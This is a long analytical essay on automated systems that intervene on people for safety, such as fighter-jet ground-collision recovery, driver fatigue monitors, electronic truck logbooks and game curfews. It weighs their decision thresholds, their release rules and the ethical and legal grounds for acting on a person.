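The system compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. It keeps calculating whether an automatic recovery started now would still clear the ground. It intervenes only when the margin has almost gone and the pilot has not pulled up. It then rolls the aircraft upright, pulls it into a climb and gives back control. The pilot can override the recovery from the control stick.

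The designers of an automatic system that keeps fighter jets from hitting the ground ranked their aims: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and prevent collisions, in that order. Preventing collisions came last because fighter pilots fly low and dive at the ground on purpose, and a system that took the controls during an ordinary attack run could cause a crash. Pilots would also turn such a system off, leaving them without its protection.

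The cost rule explains why waiting works here. It compares acting with never acting, but a system that can still act a second later should compare acting now with deciding later. Waiting a second does no harm if the recovery will work just as well, and it improves the evidence, because pilots who were going to pull up do so in the meantime. At the last possible moment, waiting is the same as never acting, so the rule applies in its simple form. By then, a pilot who has not reacted is very probably in trouble, and a life and an aircraft are at stake.

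Auto GCAS can intervene without determining why the pilot has not reacted, whether he has misjudged his height, lost his sense of which way is up, or passed out. *Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot* (Jackman, 2016) describes a cockpit video of the system rescuing an unconscious pilot, then its fourth confirmed save. A camera-based ladder would have delayed the rescue by seconds while it prompted him to respond.

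The Air Force began using the system on F-16s in 2014. In a later count, the Air Force Research Laboratory credited it with saving ten aircraft and eleven pilots. These saves are better established than most claims about prevented harm, because an aircraft diving at a hillside will predictably crash if nobody touches the controls. The count covers only successes, so judging the system as a whole also requires the number of unnecessary recoveries and the number of crashes it failed to prevent.

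Few other safety systems can wait like this, because waiting requires a danger whose course a computer can calculate and a remedy that works in seconds. Automatic emergency braking comes close. UNECE requires it in cars with driver control assistance, so those cars respond to an inattentive driver in escalating steps but wait until late to react to an obstacle ahead. With a forecast of violence, nobody can calculate the last moment at which police could still prevent the attack, so a force that wants better evidence has to guess how long it can safely wait.

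### When stopping is the dangerous step

An Auto GCAS intervention ends with the aircraft climbing safely away from the ground, but a car stopped in the middle of a motorway is in danger. This is why NHTSA is more confident about blocking an impaired driver before the car sets off than about stopping the car once it is moving.

The cost rule can include the danger of stopping. Let H be the expected harm from the stop itself, such as a lorry running into the stationary car. The stop brings this risk whether or not the driver was impaired, so acting now costs (1 − p) × C + H on average, and holding back still costs p × L. Acting is better when p × L is the larger, which gives a new threshold:

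**p > (C + H) / (C + L)**

In the earlier example of the sleepy driver, C = 1 and L = 9. A parked car has an H of zero, so the threshold is 0.1. If stopping in a motorway lane has an H of 3, the threshold rises to 0.4. If the car can reach the hard shoulder and H falls to 0.5, the threshold is 0.15. If H is as large as L, the threshold reaches 1, so the car should not stop there even if the driver is certainly impaired.

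Suppose the car estimates a 0.25 probability that the driver is impaired. The right intervention then depends on the car's surroundings. On these figures, it should not stop in its lane, but it should pull over if it can reach the shoulder. If it can't, it should keep warning the driver and prevent a restart once the driver has parked, because H is then back to zero and 0.25 is well above the threshold.

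The UNECE regulation says that if a car's assistance can change lanes after the driver confirms the move, its emergency function must also be able to change lanes on a motorway and head for a slower or emergency lane when that is safe. Cars with simpler assistance are exempt and may have to stop where they are, so the last step of the ladder has the largest H for them.

Ordering the steps of an intervention by how much they restrict the person is a problem because a more restrictive step is not always safer. A warning restricts a driver less than a speed limit, and a speed limit less than a stop, but other road users may be safer if the car drives slowly to the next exit than if it stops in front of them. Similarly, locking out a tired crane operator is sensible before a lift but reckless while the load is in the air. A designer therefore needs to know how each step affects everyone's safety,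 as well as how much it restricts the person.

### Why coming back needs a different threshold

Once a system has blocked someone, it needs a rule for letting the person return. The simplest rule ends the block as soon as the score falls below the threshold that triggered it. This works badly when the score stays close to the threshold, because small changes can repeatedly block and release the person.

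For example, two systems might each update a driver's drowsiness score, from 0 to 1, every minute and block him when it rises above 0.60. One lets him back when the score is at or below 0.60, while the other waits until it is below 0.40.

| Minute | Score | Same threshold both ways | Return only below 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | Free | Free |
| 2 | 0.61 | Blocked | Blocked |
| 3 | 0.59 | Free | Blocked |
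| 4 | 0.62 | Blocked | Blocked |
| 5 | 0.58 | Free | Blocked |
| 6 | 0.61 | Blocked | Blocked |
| 7 | 0.57 | Free | Blocked |
| 8 | 0.48 | Free | Blocked |
| 9 | 0.39 | Free | Free |

The single threshold blocks the driver three times in five minutes, though his condition may not have changed. Movements of 0.03 could easily be measurement noise. The gap between the two thresholds absorbs that noise, so the driver is blocked and unblocked only once. Engineers call this hysteresis, and thermostats use it to keep the heating from switching on and off every few seconds. UNECE similarly requires manufacturers to prevent the assistance itself from flickering between active and stand-by.

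The gap also lets the system take earlier readings into account. A driver who scores 0.58 just after scoring 0.62 is more likely to be drowsy than one who has scored 0.58 or less all night, but without the gap the system would treat them alike.

The eye rule in UNECE Regulation No. 171 shows how a warning can be avoided when its timer is too easy to reset. The car must warn a driver who looks away for five seconds, but a glance back of as little as 0.2 seconds can count as paying attention again. Under those two numbers alone, he could look at his phone for 4.8 seconds, glance up for 0.2 and repeat this for the whole journey without a warning. He would spend 96% of the journey looking away, in stretches of almost 150 metres at 110 km/h. UNECE therefore requires manufacturers to respond to repeated short glances away, for example by demanding a longer look back or warning at once, but lets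 them choose the exact thresholds.

The score that triggered a block often can't show whether to lift it, because the block has cut off the data. A driver who is kept from driving can't drift out of his lane, and a suspended user can't post anything alarming, so their scores may fall only because there is nothing left to measure. The system then needs other evidence, such as hours of rest, a test result or someone's judgement.

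The gap also makes the driver in the example lose seven minutes instead of three. It is worse for a driver with small eyes whom the camera scores at 0.45 when he is wide awake. A single threshold at 0.60 would rarely block him, but with the gap, one bad reading above 0.60 blocks him indefinitely because his score never falls below 0.40. Any system with a separate threshold for return therefore needs an exit that does not depend on the sensor, either a time limit or a person who can look at the driver.

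It hardly matters that one driver at 0.50 is blocked while another at 0.50 drives on if the block lasts only a few minutes. But when a block keeps someone out of work for months, noise in the instrument no longer justifies treating the two differently. The company would have to show that the first high score established something about the blocked driver that is still true.

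## What justifies acting on a person, and how much

A company that keeps a driver out of work for months needs a reason it could give him to his face. The cost rule supplies only part of one, because it treats all harm alike, whether the driver endangers himself or a stranger, and whether or not he agreed to the system when he took the job. A fuller argument for intervening has five premises:

1. The person poses a serious risk.
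2. The system has good enough evidence of that risk.
3. The intervention would reduce the risk.
4. No milder step would reduce it well enough.
5. The harm that the intervention is likely to prevent outweighs its cost to the person.

Anyone who thinks an intervention wrong has to reject at least one of these, or else object to who is carrying it out.

### Where the argument can fail

A serious risk is best understood as one beyond what the ordinary rules of the activity allow. A system that stops a tired driver of forty-five but not a rested nineteen-year-old may seem to single out the older man, since the younger driver may be more likely to crash. But society accepted the risk of inexperience when it gave the nineteen-year-old a licence, and it never accepted the risk of driving half asleep. This definition requires a tolerated level of risk for comparison. There is no such level for a vague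 danger such as "instability", so whoever sets the threshold also decides how much is normal.

Evidence can be poor because the sensor is inaccurate, which better sensors and honestly reported error rates can address. It can also be right on average but have no real connection to the person being assessed. That objection is harder to answer, and it matters most for predictions of violence.

An intervention may also move or hide the danger instead of reducing it. A driver whom one ride-hailing app has taken offline can open a rival's app, and a miner who fears for his job may learn to hide his yawns. A partial reduction in harm may still be worth having, but only the harm actually prevented should count in the intervention's favour. If half of the blocked drivers carry on elsewhere, the block prevents roughly half the crashes its designer expected, while the drivers who obey it still lose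 all their earnings for that time.

The requirement to use the mildest step usually counts an alternative only if it works nearly as well at a bearable cost. Without that limit, it would rule out almost every intervention, since a haulage firm could put two drivers in every cab instead of locking anyone out. Gerald Dworkin's essay *Paternalism* (1972) is stricter, at least for restrictions meant to protect the person restricted. It holds that society must choose the alternative that leaves people free, even if it is expensive or inconvenient. A firm that chose a lockout because it was cheaper than a second driver would not meet this standard.

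The last premise weighs one person's loss against other people's gain, and that person may ask why he should lose wages to make strangers safer. If he really is dangerous, a good answer is that leaving him alone would expose the strangers to a risk they never agreed to carry. That answer is little comfort to someone the system flagged by mistake, who endangered nobody. The most the company can do for him is keep his loss small, end the intervention quickly and compensate him for what he lost.

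### For others, for oneself, or by agreement

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may use force against a competent adult only to prevent harm to others. This harm principle covers most of the systems described so far, because they deal with people who, like tired drivers, endanger others who did not agree to the risk. It can in principle justify enforced rest, removal from a role and containment, but each suits a different danger. Enforced rest suits a danger that passes with time, while removal suits one that lasts but exists only in the role. A pilot who can no longer fly safely, for example, may be no danger outside the cockpit. Containment makes sense only if the danger goes wherever the person goes, which is true of very few people.

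Paternalism means restricting people for their own good. Mill rejected it for adults who know what they are doing, but he allowed a passer-by to pull someone back from an unsafe bridge if there is no time to warn them, since they don't want to fall in the river. Joel Feinberg built on this idea in *Harm to Self* (1986). His soft paternalism permits stopping someone from acting on a dangerous choice if the choice is not really voluntary, or stopping them for long enough to find out whether it is. Hard paternalism permits interference even when the person understands the danger and accepts it.

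Soft paternalism supports enforced rest well, because a driver fighting sleep has not chosen to close his eyes at 110 km/h. It can also support brief containment of someone who is delirious. In both cases the justification ends once the person can choose again, so it rarely supports removal from a role. If a prospector who works long hours alone in his own mine still wants to carry on after a good night's sleep and a frank talk with a doctor, only hard paternalism could justify stopping him. Dworkin defended some hard paternalism by arguing that rational people would agree in advance to certain limits, as insurance against their own foreseeable weakness. That argument is plausible for seat belts but much less so for livelihoods, because few people would agree in advance to let someone else take theirs away.

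Consent is a separate justification for intervening. Mill thought that nobody should be punished simply for being drunk, but that a soldier or policeman should be punished for being drunk on duty. Someone who takes a safety-critical job accepts demands that others don't face, such as breath tests and limits on hours.

A worker who needs the wage has little choice about consenting. Consent can also be too vague to cover a particular measure. For example, a trucker who agreed to drug tests did not agree to wear a headband that reads his brainwaves. When consent is weak for either reason, the safety of other people may still justify the intervention. Real consent allows the employer to act on weaker evidence. A pilot who took the job knowing how often the test is wrong has less reason to complain when it grounds her for a day than a motorist whose new car stops him from driving for a day.

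An employment contract cannot justify containment by itself. An employee can resign, and an earlier agreement to stay in a locked room does little to justify keeping someone there once they ask to leave.

| Ground | Enforced rest | Removal from a role | Containment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting others | Yes, while the danger lasts | Yes, if the danger is lasting and tied to the role | Only for a grave danger that follows the person |
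| Soft paternalism | Yes, until the person can choose | Rarely | Briefly, until the person can choose |
| Hard paternalism | Only if the cost is slight | Very hard to defend | Very hard to defend |
| Consent on taking the job | Yes, within what was agreed | Yes, within what was agreed | No |

A company should know why it is intervening, because the reason limits what it may do next. If it suspends a courier for his own good, it has no reason to continue once he is rested and has decided to return to work. If it suspends him because he might hit a cyclist, his wishes matter less, but the company needs evidence that he endangers cyclists.

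### This person, or people like this

*Liability and Individualized Evidence* (Thomson, 1986) describes an invented case in which a woman driving at night swerves to avoid a weaving taxi, crashes and breaks both legs. She couldn't see the taxi's colour, but six in ten of the town's taxis belonged to Red Cab. In a civil suit she only has to show that Red Cab was more likely than not to blame, and 0.6 is more than half. Yet most people are uneasy about making the company pay.

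A higher probability doesn't remove the unease. In another of Thomson's cases, two men independently try to kill a third by firing at him at the same moment. One fires 95 pellets and the other five, and a single pellet kills him. There is a 95% chance that it came from the first man's gun, but it still seems wrong to convict him of murder on that figure. The same objection applies to a risk score. A high score shows that similar people are often dangerous, but the person the system stops may not be.

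Thomson suspects that people feel these cases lack a causal connection between the evidence and the fact. A witness who saw a red taxi would supply one, because the taxi being red would explain what he saw. A drunken party for Red Cab's drivers that evening would also supply one, because it would explain why one of them was weaving. Without such a connection, a jury that reaches the right verdict does so only by luck.

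Most fatigue systems meet this standard. Sleepiness makes eyelids droop, so a camera detects an effect of sleepiness, like the witness's report. DiDi's 13-hour count measures a cause, like the party, because long hours make people tired. Predicted violence is more difficult because an attack that hasn't happened can't have caused any evidence. But an intention to attack could cause both a message today and an assault next week, so a message announcing a plan is evidence about its writer. A score based on a man's age, his postcode and other men's records usually has no such causal connection that anyone can identify.

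In *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*, Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012) call a belief "sensitive" if the person would most probably not have held it had it been false. Suppose 1,000 people are in a stadium and only ten bought tickets. A court that convicts John of gatecrashing on those figures has a 99% chance of being right, but it would also have convicted him if he had been one of the ten. A video of him climbing the fence is better evidence, because if he had paid there would almost certainly be no such video.

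A designer can likewise ask whether a safety system would have flagged a person even if nothing had been wrong. A drowsiness camera may flag an alert driver with small eyes, even though it is measuring his own eyelids. The evidence has to respond to the person's actual condition, and it also has to make the danger probable enough. The 99.9% alcohol detector would almost never flag any particular sober driver, yet most of its blocks would be wrong because sober drivers far outnumber drunk ones.

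One reply to the objection is that all evidence is ultimately statistical. A witness who is right 70% of the time is wrong about 30 vehicles in every hundred, just as a guess based on a 70% market share would be. Thomson can accept this, because she doesn't claim that evidence like the witness's report is more reliable. She wants the evidence to be causally connected to the taxi's colour, and statistics about the witness affect how confident a jury can be that the colour caused his report.

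Enoch and colleagues raise a more serious objection to their own idea. They ask whether parents would choose for their children a criminal justice system that convicts only on the philosophically respectable kind of evidence, or one that convicts fewer innocent people. They think preferring the first would be a kind of fetishism. Safety systems present much the same choice. If adding crude group data to a camera's readings would strand fewer sober people and let fewer drunk drivers through, refusing to add it would hurt people for the sake of a principle.

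They still think courts have a practical reason for caution about statistical evidence, adapted from the legal scholar Chris Sanchirico. If a court will convict John on the stadium's figures, he gains nothing by buying a ticket. A violence score based on things a person can't change has the same defect, because years of good behaviour wouldn't lower it. A DiDi driver, by contrast, can avoid the block by taking his break in time.

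The underlying theory is still disputed. Michael Pardo holds that safety, roughly whether a belief could easily have been false, should matter in law. Enoch and Spectre defend their own account against him in *Sensitivity, safety, and the law* (2019). A score that rests on group traits and is wrong four times in five fails on either view.

Courts also blame people, whereas a safety system is supposed to prevent harm. Enoch and colleagues suggest that, for some precautions against harm, relying on statistical evidence isn't suspect at all. A rule that grounds every pilot who has been awake for 20 hours seems fair, although some of them would have flown well. This reasoning works well for short, mild interventions but weakens as the person stands to lose more, because a man who has lost his career to a precaution is about as badly off as one who lost it as a penalty. Thomson similarly argues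 that a speaker needs surer grounds for claiming to know something the more a listener would lose by wrongly relying on the claim, compared with what he would lose by ignoring it. Statistics about a group are enough to justify a ten-minute stop, but a person facing a night in a cell can reasonably demand evidence of what he himself has done or said, or of the condition he is in.

### Detaining people who have done nothing yet

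Preventive detention means holding people for what they might do. Suppose a risk score picks out 100 people, 20 of whom would commit a serious assault within a year. Detaining all of them for the year would prevent 20 assaults but also take a year of freedom from each of 80 harmless people. A rule that weighs only these two harms would justify the detention if an assault were more than four times as bad as a lost year.

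That calculation omits the year that the other 20 lose. They would have attacked someone, but they have not done so yet and might have been talked out of it, so their lost year has to count for something. If it counts in full, the cost C applies to everyone the police detain, and the condition for acting becomes p × L > C. With p at 0.2, an assault would have to be more than five times as bad as a lost year to justify detention. Many people would say that it is and still be appalled at locking up all 100.

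Defenders of preventive detention point to quarantine. A health authority may isolate someone with a dangerous infection, even though that person has done nothing wrong and might never infect anyone. Being killed by a virus is no better for the victim than being killed by a man with a knife, so it seems arbitrary to allow detention for one danger and forbid it for the other.

Opponents reply that a carrier can't decide not to be infectious, whereas a person with a high violence score can decide not to attack anyone. Detaining him treats him as though he had already chosen to attack. Most people with high scores would choose not to, as 80 of the 100 do here. The argument is weaker if illness has taken away the person's ability to choose, which makes his case closer to quarantine. It is also weaker if he has bought a weapon and set out for the victim's house, but those acts are usually already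 a crime under ordinary law.

The comparison with quarantine also has a practical problem. Quarantine ends when the incubation period is over or a test is negative, but no such test exists for a forecast of violence, since good conduct in a locked room shows little about conduct outside it. Anyone who uses quarantine to justify detaining people on a score should therefore accept its limits as well, though few such schemes would meet all four: a short period, decent conditions, a clear way out, and compensation for people held for the benefit of others.

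International standards limit detention based on a forecast, even in a national emergency. The United Nations' *Siracusa Principles on the Limitation and Derogation Provisions* (1985) interpret the main treaty on civil and political rights. According to Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center, 31 independent experts developed them in 1984 because governments were regularly abusing their emergency powers. The principles require an emergency measure to respond to an actual, clear, present or imminent danger, and fear of a potential danger is not enough. Governments may not detain anyone indefinitely, and an independent tribunal must periodically review whether anyone held without charge should remain in detention. If a risk score alone would not justify detention in an emergency, it is hard to see how it could in ordinary circumstances.

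### The test courts use

Proportionality gives judges an orderly way to ask most of the same questions. Lord Reed (2026), in *What judges talk about when they talk about proportionality*, describes the version he set out as a judge of the UK Supreme Court in a 2013 case about sanctions on an Iranian bank. In plainer words, the court asks:

1. Is the aim important enough to justify limiting a right?
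2. Does the measure have a rational connection with that aim?
3. Could a less intrusive measure do the job without giving up too much of the aim?
4. Is the harm to the people restricted greater than the benefit, counting only what the measure will actually contribute to the aim?

Reed stresses the final question, whether a measure's harm outweighs its benefit, because the others all concern the measure's purpose. A lockout could have a vital aim, work perfectly and be the mildest option available, and still ruin people for a small gain in safety.

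Article 52(1) of the Charter of Fundamental Rights of the European Union (2012) sets conditions that the cost rule omits. Any limit on a right must be provided for by law, respect the essence of that right, be necessary, and genuinely serve a recognised public interest or protect other people's rights. A detention scheme that no law provides for would fail this test even if its scores were accurate.

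The United Nations principles allow states to limit certain rights to deal with a serious threat to the health of a population or of individual people. The measures must aim specifically at preventing disease or injury or at caring for the sick and injured, and must be no more restrictive than that purpose requires. The state has to justify the limit, and the person affected must be able to challenge its abuse. By contrast, a driver whose small eyes look closed to a monitoring system usually has to convince a company that he was awake.

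The Court of Justice of the European Union has applied these ideas to an automated system that screens air passengers' booking data for signs of terrorism and serious crime. Its press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19* (2022), summarises the ruling. The system produced a fairly substantial number of false positives in 2018 and 2019, and the court held that the system's suitability depended essentially on a second, non-automated check of each match. The screening criteria had to take account of evidence in a passenger's favour, and the authorities could not use self-learning software that changes the criteria without human review.

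A match led only to further examination, which is mild compared with losing a job, so the argument for a human check is even stronger when the consequence is worse. But the court never clarified how many false positives would make such a system disproportionate, as noted on Verfassungsblog (2023), a constitutional law site. The cost rule can help answer that question if someone is willing to state C and L openly.

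A measure can pass the test in court without being the best choice. Reed explains that judges may not simply replace the original decision with their own, and that they give weight to the decision-maker's expertise. A designer who uses the test before building anything has no reason to be so deferential. British human rights law binds public authorities, so a ride-hailing company's lockout would not normally face the test directly, though a law requiring the lockout could.

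### A surgeon, a fire and a polar winter

Suppose a monitor flags a surgeon as exhausted 20 minutes before the end of an operation. Protecting the patient is an important enough aim, the surgeon has probably agreed to limits of this kind as part of her job, and she would lose little by stepping back. But stopping her might not help. If her tiredness adds a 1 in 200 chance of serious injury, and leaving the patient open while a replacement drives in adds a 1 in 50 chance, the intervention creates four times as much danger as it removes, so it fails for lack of a rational connection with its aim.

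If a fresh colleague is already in the room, a handover at a safe point may well be right. Otherwise, the monitor should alert the team, let the surgeon finish, and then enforce rest by keeping her from starting the next operation. This burdens her little but delays the next patient's care. The hospital should count that delay because the test mainly covers effects on the person restricted.

A car that won't start for an impaired driver is harder to justify when the driver is fleeing danger. Imagine a woman who has drunk three glasses of wine when a wildfire reaches her road, or when a violent partner comes home. On most nights, protecting other road users is a good reason to keep her from driving. But suppose that tonight her drive carries a 1 in 2,000 chance of killing someone, while staying carries a 1 in 50 chance that she dies. Blocking the car then fails the final balance by a wide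 margin, and nobody could defend it as being for her own good.

The car, however, cannot detect the fire, and its maker has to choose one rule for everybody. Reed notes that a general rule can be proportionate even if it produces hard cases, as the European Court of Human Rights has accepted. But if detectors in every American car caused 354 million blocks a year, as in the earlier calculation, and one block in 100,000 trapped somebody in danger, they would trap about 3,500 people a year. That weakens any argument that such escapes are too rare to matter.

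A milder rule could let the driver declare an emergency and drive at a limited speed, with the car recording the declaration. Some drunk drivers would lie, but if one in ten did, the system would still stop the other nine. A lockout with no emergency override therefore fails the requirement to use the least intrusive measure that works, unless the maker can show that so many drivers would lie that the override would defeat the lockout's purpose.

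The last case is the only engineer at a polar research station, who keeps the generators running through the winter. In June, software that analyses his voice and messages flags him as unstable, and no aircraft can land before October. Everyone might freeze if he sabotaged the generators, so the reason for acting is very serious, but the evidence against him is weak. Months of darkness with the same eleven people would make almost anyone sound odd, so the software might well have flagged him even if he were harmless. Its baseline for normal speech may also have come from people who were at home.

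Removing him from his role would leave nobody to repair a failed generator, which is the disaster the station's crew is trying to prevent. Containment would do the same and also take away his liberty. Even if the commander meant it to last a few days, it would last for months because no relief can reach the station. His contract doesn't settle whether either step is justified. He may have agreed to psychological monitoring, but he has no practical way to withdraw that consent because he can't resign and go home.

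Several milder steps are available. A doctor can talk to the man by satellite link, a colleague can work beside him, and the commander can lock away the rifles, which the man doesn't need for his work on the generators. An engineer elsewhere can teach a second person the essential repairs, which would be sensible even if the man is well. The score alone doesn't justify the commander going further than this.

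The answer changes if a colleague finds him cutting a fuel line. There is then evidence of something he has done, the danger is immediate, and leaving him at the generators is no longer the safer option. The commander may confine him for as long as that remains true, and should already have someone else learning to run the generators.

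## Enforced rest

Millions of people already work or play under automated systems that make them rest. Some of these systems use a timer, and others detect a person's state, such as whether their eyes are closing. There is field evidence on both kinds from trucking.

### The electronic logbook

Freight truckers in the United States may drive at most 11 hours within a 14-hour window, and must then take 10 hours off. Federal limits on their hours go back to the 1930s. Since then, drivers, employers and customers have got round them when money was at stake, according to Levinson in *'Data Driven' Review*. Paper logbooks made this easy. On 18 December 2017 the US Department of Transportation began requiring nearly all long-distance trucks to carry an electronic logging device, which connects to the engine and is much harder to falsify. The department had estimated that the devices would prevent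 1,844 crashes and 26 deaths a year.

An electronic logging device (ELD) records a truck driver's hours but doesn't stop the truck. The law requires rest after 11 hours of driving, but a driver can keep going unless an inspector pulls him over and sees the violation in his log, and these roadside checks are rare. Safety+Health's *Study questions whether FMCSA's ELD mandate for truckers 'has improved safety'* reported that from April 2018 inspectors could also order drivers without a device off the road.

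Scott, Balthrop and Miller (2021), in *Unintended responses to IT-enabled monitoring*, studied the mandate's effects using about four million roadside inspections and every federally recordable crash from January 2017 to September 2018. Many of the largest carriers had installed the devices years earlier, so the mandate changed little for them, and the researchers used eight of these firms as a control group. They compared the change among small carriers with the change among the eight over the same months. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that hit all carriers alike, such as a bad winter.

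Drivers obeyed the hours rules more often after the ELD mandate. Carriers with a single truck had 43% fewer hours violations, according to the University of Arkansas' *New research questions benefits of federally mandated truck monitoring devices*. *Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?*, an earlier MHL News article by the same three researchers, gives the raw figures for independent owner-operators. Inspectors found an intentional violation in 10.6% of inspections before the mandate, 8.0% in the first months and 6.0% once strict enforcement began. The researchers suspect that violations persist because inspections are so infrequent.

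Crashes among the small carriers did not fall, and may have risen. Owner-operators had 11.6% more crashes a week than in the same part of 2017, while the large carriers had slightly fewer, a difference that could be due to chance. Single-truck carriers also committed 26% more unsafe-driving violations, such as speeding and following too closely. Owner-operators' raw weekly crash count rose more, from 248 to 356, but that count is not adjusted for changes that affected every carrier.

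The likely reason is pay. Most of these drivers are paid by how much they haul, so they earn nothing while resting. Suppose a driver gets 60 cents a mile, averages 62 miles an hour and used to drive 12 hours a day, including one he didn't record. He covered 744 miles a day. Limited to 11 hours, he covers 682 and loses about $37 a day. To make up the loss, he has to average nearly 68 miles an hour, and at that speed his truck carries 19% more energy into a collision.

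Loading delays make the pressure worse, because the 14-hour window keeps running while a driver waits. If a warehouse holds him for five hours, he has nine left to drive. Truckers News' *New book considers the impact of electronic logging devices on drivers* reports that many drivers told Karen Levy, who wrote the book, that waiting time and low pay were the industry's real problems. Large carriers are less affected because they can afford spare trailers, so their drivers can drop one and leave with another.

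A little extra speeding can cancel the benefit of rest. Suppose fatigue contributes to 20% of crashes, which is at the upper end of published estimates, and stricter limits on driving hours prevent a quarter of those, or 5% of all crashes. Faster driving would cancel that reduction if it made the other 80% just over 6% more frequent.

The result on crashes is less certain than the result on hours. Small carriers may simply have driven more in 2018. Scott and colleagues adjusted for freight volumes and newly registered firms, but neither measures how far each truck travelled. Their data also end less than nine months after the mandate began, and they asked others to repeat the work. The evidence that the promised fall in crashes did not happen is stronger than the evidence that the devices caused crashes. FreightWaves' *Federal law designed to make trucking safer may have aggravated worst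 issues* reported that the US government could not confirm any improvement in safety either.

### Two apps, two clocks

A ride-hailing app can enforce a limit on drivers' hours without an inspector, because it can stop offering them passengers. DiDi's app does this after 13 hours online. In 2018, Uber began requiring drivers in the United States to go offline for six hours after 12 hours of driving.

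Each ride-hailing company counts only the hours a driver spends on its own app. A driver who has spent 12 hours on one app can open another and start again from zero. Perhaps more commonly, he runs two apps at once and takes whichever fare comes first, so 16 hours at the wheel may appear as eight in each company's records. Both companies have followed their own rules, but neither can tell from its own data that he is exhausted.

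Closing this gap requires someone to count hours by driver instead of by app. New York City's taxi regulator can do this because it collects trip records from all the large companies, and it limits each driver to a combined ten hours of carrying passengers in any 24. The drawback is that a public body holds a detailed record of where and when each driver works. That record still leaves out other work, such as a night shift in a warehouse before the first fare. Even if the count covered all work, a driver paid by the trip would have the same reason to hurry as the trucker.

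### An alarm, then a phone call

A time limit also misses people who are tired at the start of the day. Data from an Australian freight company's trucks provide some evidence of how many there are and how an alarm can help. Between 2011 and 2015, the company introduced cameras that track the driver's eyelids, pupils and head position. Whenever the software detected a possible fatigue event, a trained analyst at the camera vendor's operations centre watched a three-second video and decided whether it was real. An event counted only if the driver's eyes were closed for at least 1.5 seconds.

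The company used the cameras in three stages. In the first, they recorded events without alerting anyone in the truck or at the company. In the second, a sound and a vibrating seat warned the driver immediately. In the third, the analyst also told the company's dispatch centre about each event she had confirmed, and the dispatcher could talk to the driver, recommend a break or send someone to replace him.

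| Stage | Confirmed events per 1,000 hours of driving | Estimated chance of an event in the first three hours of a trip | Event rate compared with the silent stage, adjusted for hours driven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent recording | 56 | 8.5% | – |
| Alarm to the driver | 17.9 | 2.8% | 66% lower |
| Alarm, plus a report to the company | 1.3 | 0.3% | 94% lower |

In the silent stage, a truck had a confirmed event about once every 18 hours of driving. The interval rose to 56 hours with the alarm alone, and to roughly 770 hours when the company was also told about events. Only 16 trucks were in use throughout all three stages, and their event rate fell slightly more, by 69% and then 97%. The three-hour column shows the weakness of time limits most clearly, because an 11-hour limit would not have prevented any of those events.

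The stages ran one after another, and trucks were not randomly assigned to them, so other changes at the company may account for part of the fall. The company already had a strong safety programme, so the results may not carry over to a less careful firm. The study measured eye closure rather than crashes. Seeing Machines, which sells the cameras, paid for the research, and one of the researchers had become a senior scientist there.

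The researchers also never learned what the company did after each report. The 94% therefore measures the combined effect of the alarm and the employer being told, and doesn't show how many drivers had to rest. Drivers may have slept better before a shift because they knew the office would hear about it. Some may also have learned to avoid detection. Certain sunglasses block the infrared light that the camera needs, and the system discards images in which it can't follow the eyelids, so a driver who wanted to avoid the phone call could lower his count by wearing them.

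Other trials also support a role for the employer. Lenné and Fitzharris (2016), in *Real-time feedback reduces the incidence of fatigue events in heavy vehicle fleets*, followed 49 trucks at three South African firms for five months and found that fatigue events fell by 93% with the same technology. Bell, Taylor and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluation of an in-vehicle monitoring system (IVMS) to reduce risky driving behaviors*, compared in-cab warning lights alone with lights plus coaching, in which supervisors reviewed videos of risky driving with the driver. The lights alone did no better than no feedback, but adding coaching clearly reduced risky driving. The system responded to harsh manoeuvres, not sleepiness, and drivers usually know when they have braked hard, which may be why the lights added so little.

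More recently, three Australian research groups compared several technologies for detecting tired drivers and favoured two: eyelid cameras and a sleepiness test before the driver sets out (NRMA, *The best safety systems to prevent driver fatigue*, 2025). A driver who fails the test is still at the depot, so nobody has to stop a loaded truck on the road.

### Who stands the driver down

In the Australian fleet, the alarm sounded in the cab for every event the software detected, but the company received a report only after the analyst had watched the video and accepted the event as real. A driver looking down at his lap might therefore get a shaken seat but no phone call. It is sensible to tolerate more false alarms in the cab than in reports to the company, because a shaken seat barely affects the driver, while a call could end his shift early.

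The analyst told the dispatch centre rather than ordering the driver off the road herself, and the company then followed its own fatigue management plan. This leaves the decision with someone who can ask the driver how he slept and who knows where the next rest area is, but who also wants the load delivered by morning.

How soon a firm should stand a driver down depends partly on how easily it can replace him. A haul truck in an open-cut mine is usually minutes from a break room, where a supervisor can meet the driver and put another operator in the cab. A mine can therefore stand a driver down after one confirmed microsleep. If a road train is 300 kilometres from its depot, the dispatcher may have to send the driver to the next lay-by to sleep, and send a relief driver only if he has a second microsleep after resting. Writing this rule down in advance makes it harder for the dispatcher to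 make an exception for a particular load.

### Curfews on games

Online games allow stricter enforcement, because the company's server can log the player out at the set time. Two governments have used this to limit children's play. The children lose no wages, so their reasons for evading the block differ from a trucker's.

From November 2011, South Korea blocked children under 16 from online games between midnight and 6 a.m. *Effect of the Online Game Shutdown Policy on Internet Use* (Choi, Cho and colleagues, 2018) compared about 244,000 survey responses from children covered by the law and from older teenagers. In 2012 the law was associated with 3.6 minutes less internet use a day. By 2014 the difference was about one minute and could have been chance, and the 2015 estimate was a slight increase in use. The study found no change in sleep or internet addiction.

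Such a small effect is not very surprising, since most children under 16 are in bed for much of the blocked period. The law was more noticeable to those who were still up playing. In 2012 a teenage professional had to leave a StarCraft II match in a French tournament at 11:58 p.m., as Kang recalls in *Shutdown Policy, Let There Be No Second Mistake*. South Korea abolished the shutdown in 2021.

From November 2019, China allowed under-18s to play online games for 90 minutes a day, or three hours on public holidays, and not at all between 10 p.m. and 8 a.m. From September 2021, it allowed them to play only from 8 to 9 p.m. on Fridays, weekends and public holidays. Players have to register with an official identity document, and the game logs minors out when their time is up.

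The largest study of the 2019 limits found no reduction in heavy play. Zendle, Flick and colleagues (2023), in *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming*, analysed seven billion hours of play in the 11 weeks before and after the rule took effect. The share of accounts that played heavily in a given week, defined as more than four hours a day on six days, rose from 0.77% to 0.88%. Heavy play rose by as much or more in many other countries over the same period, so they do not conclude that the rule backfired.

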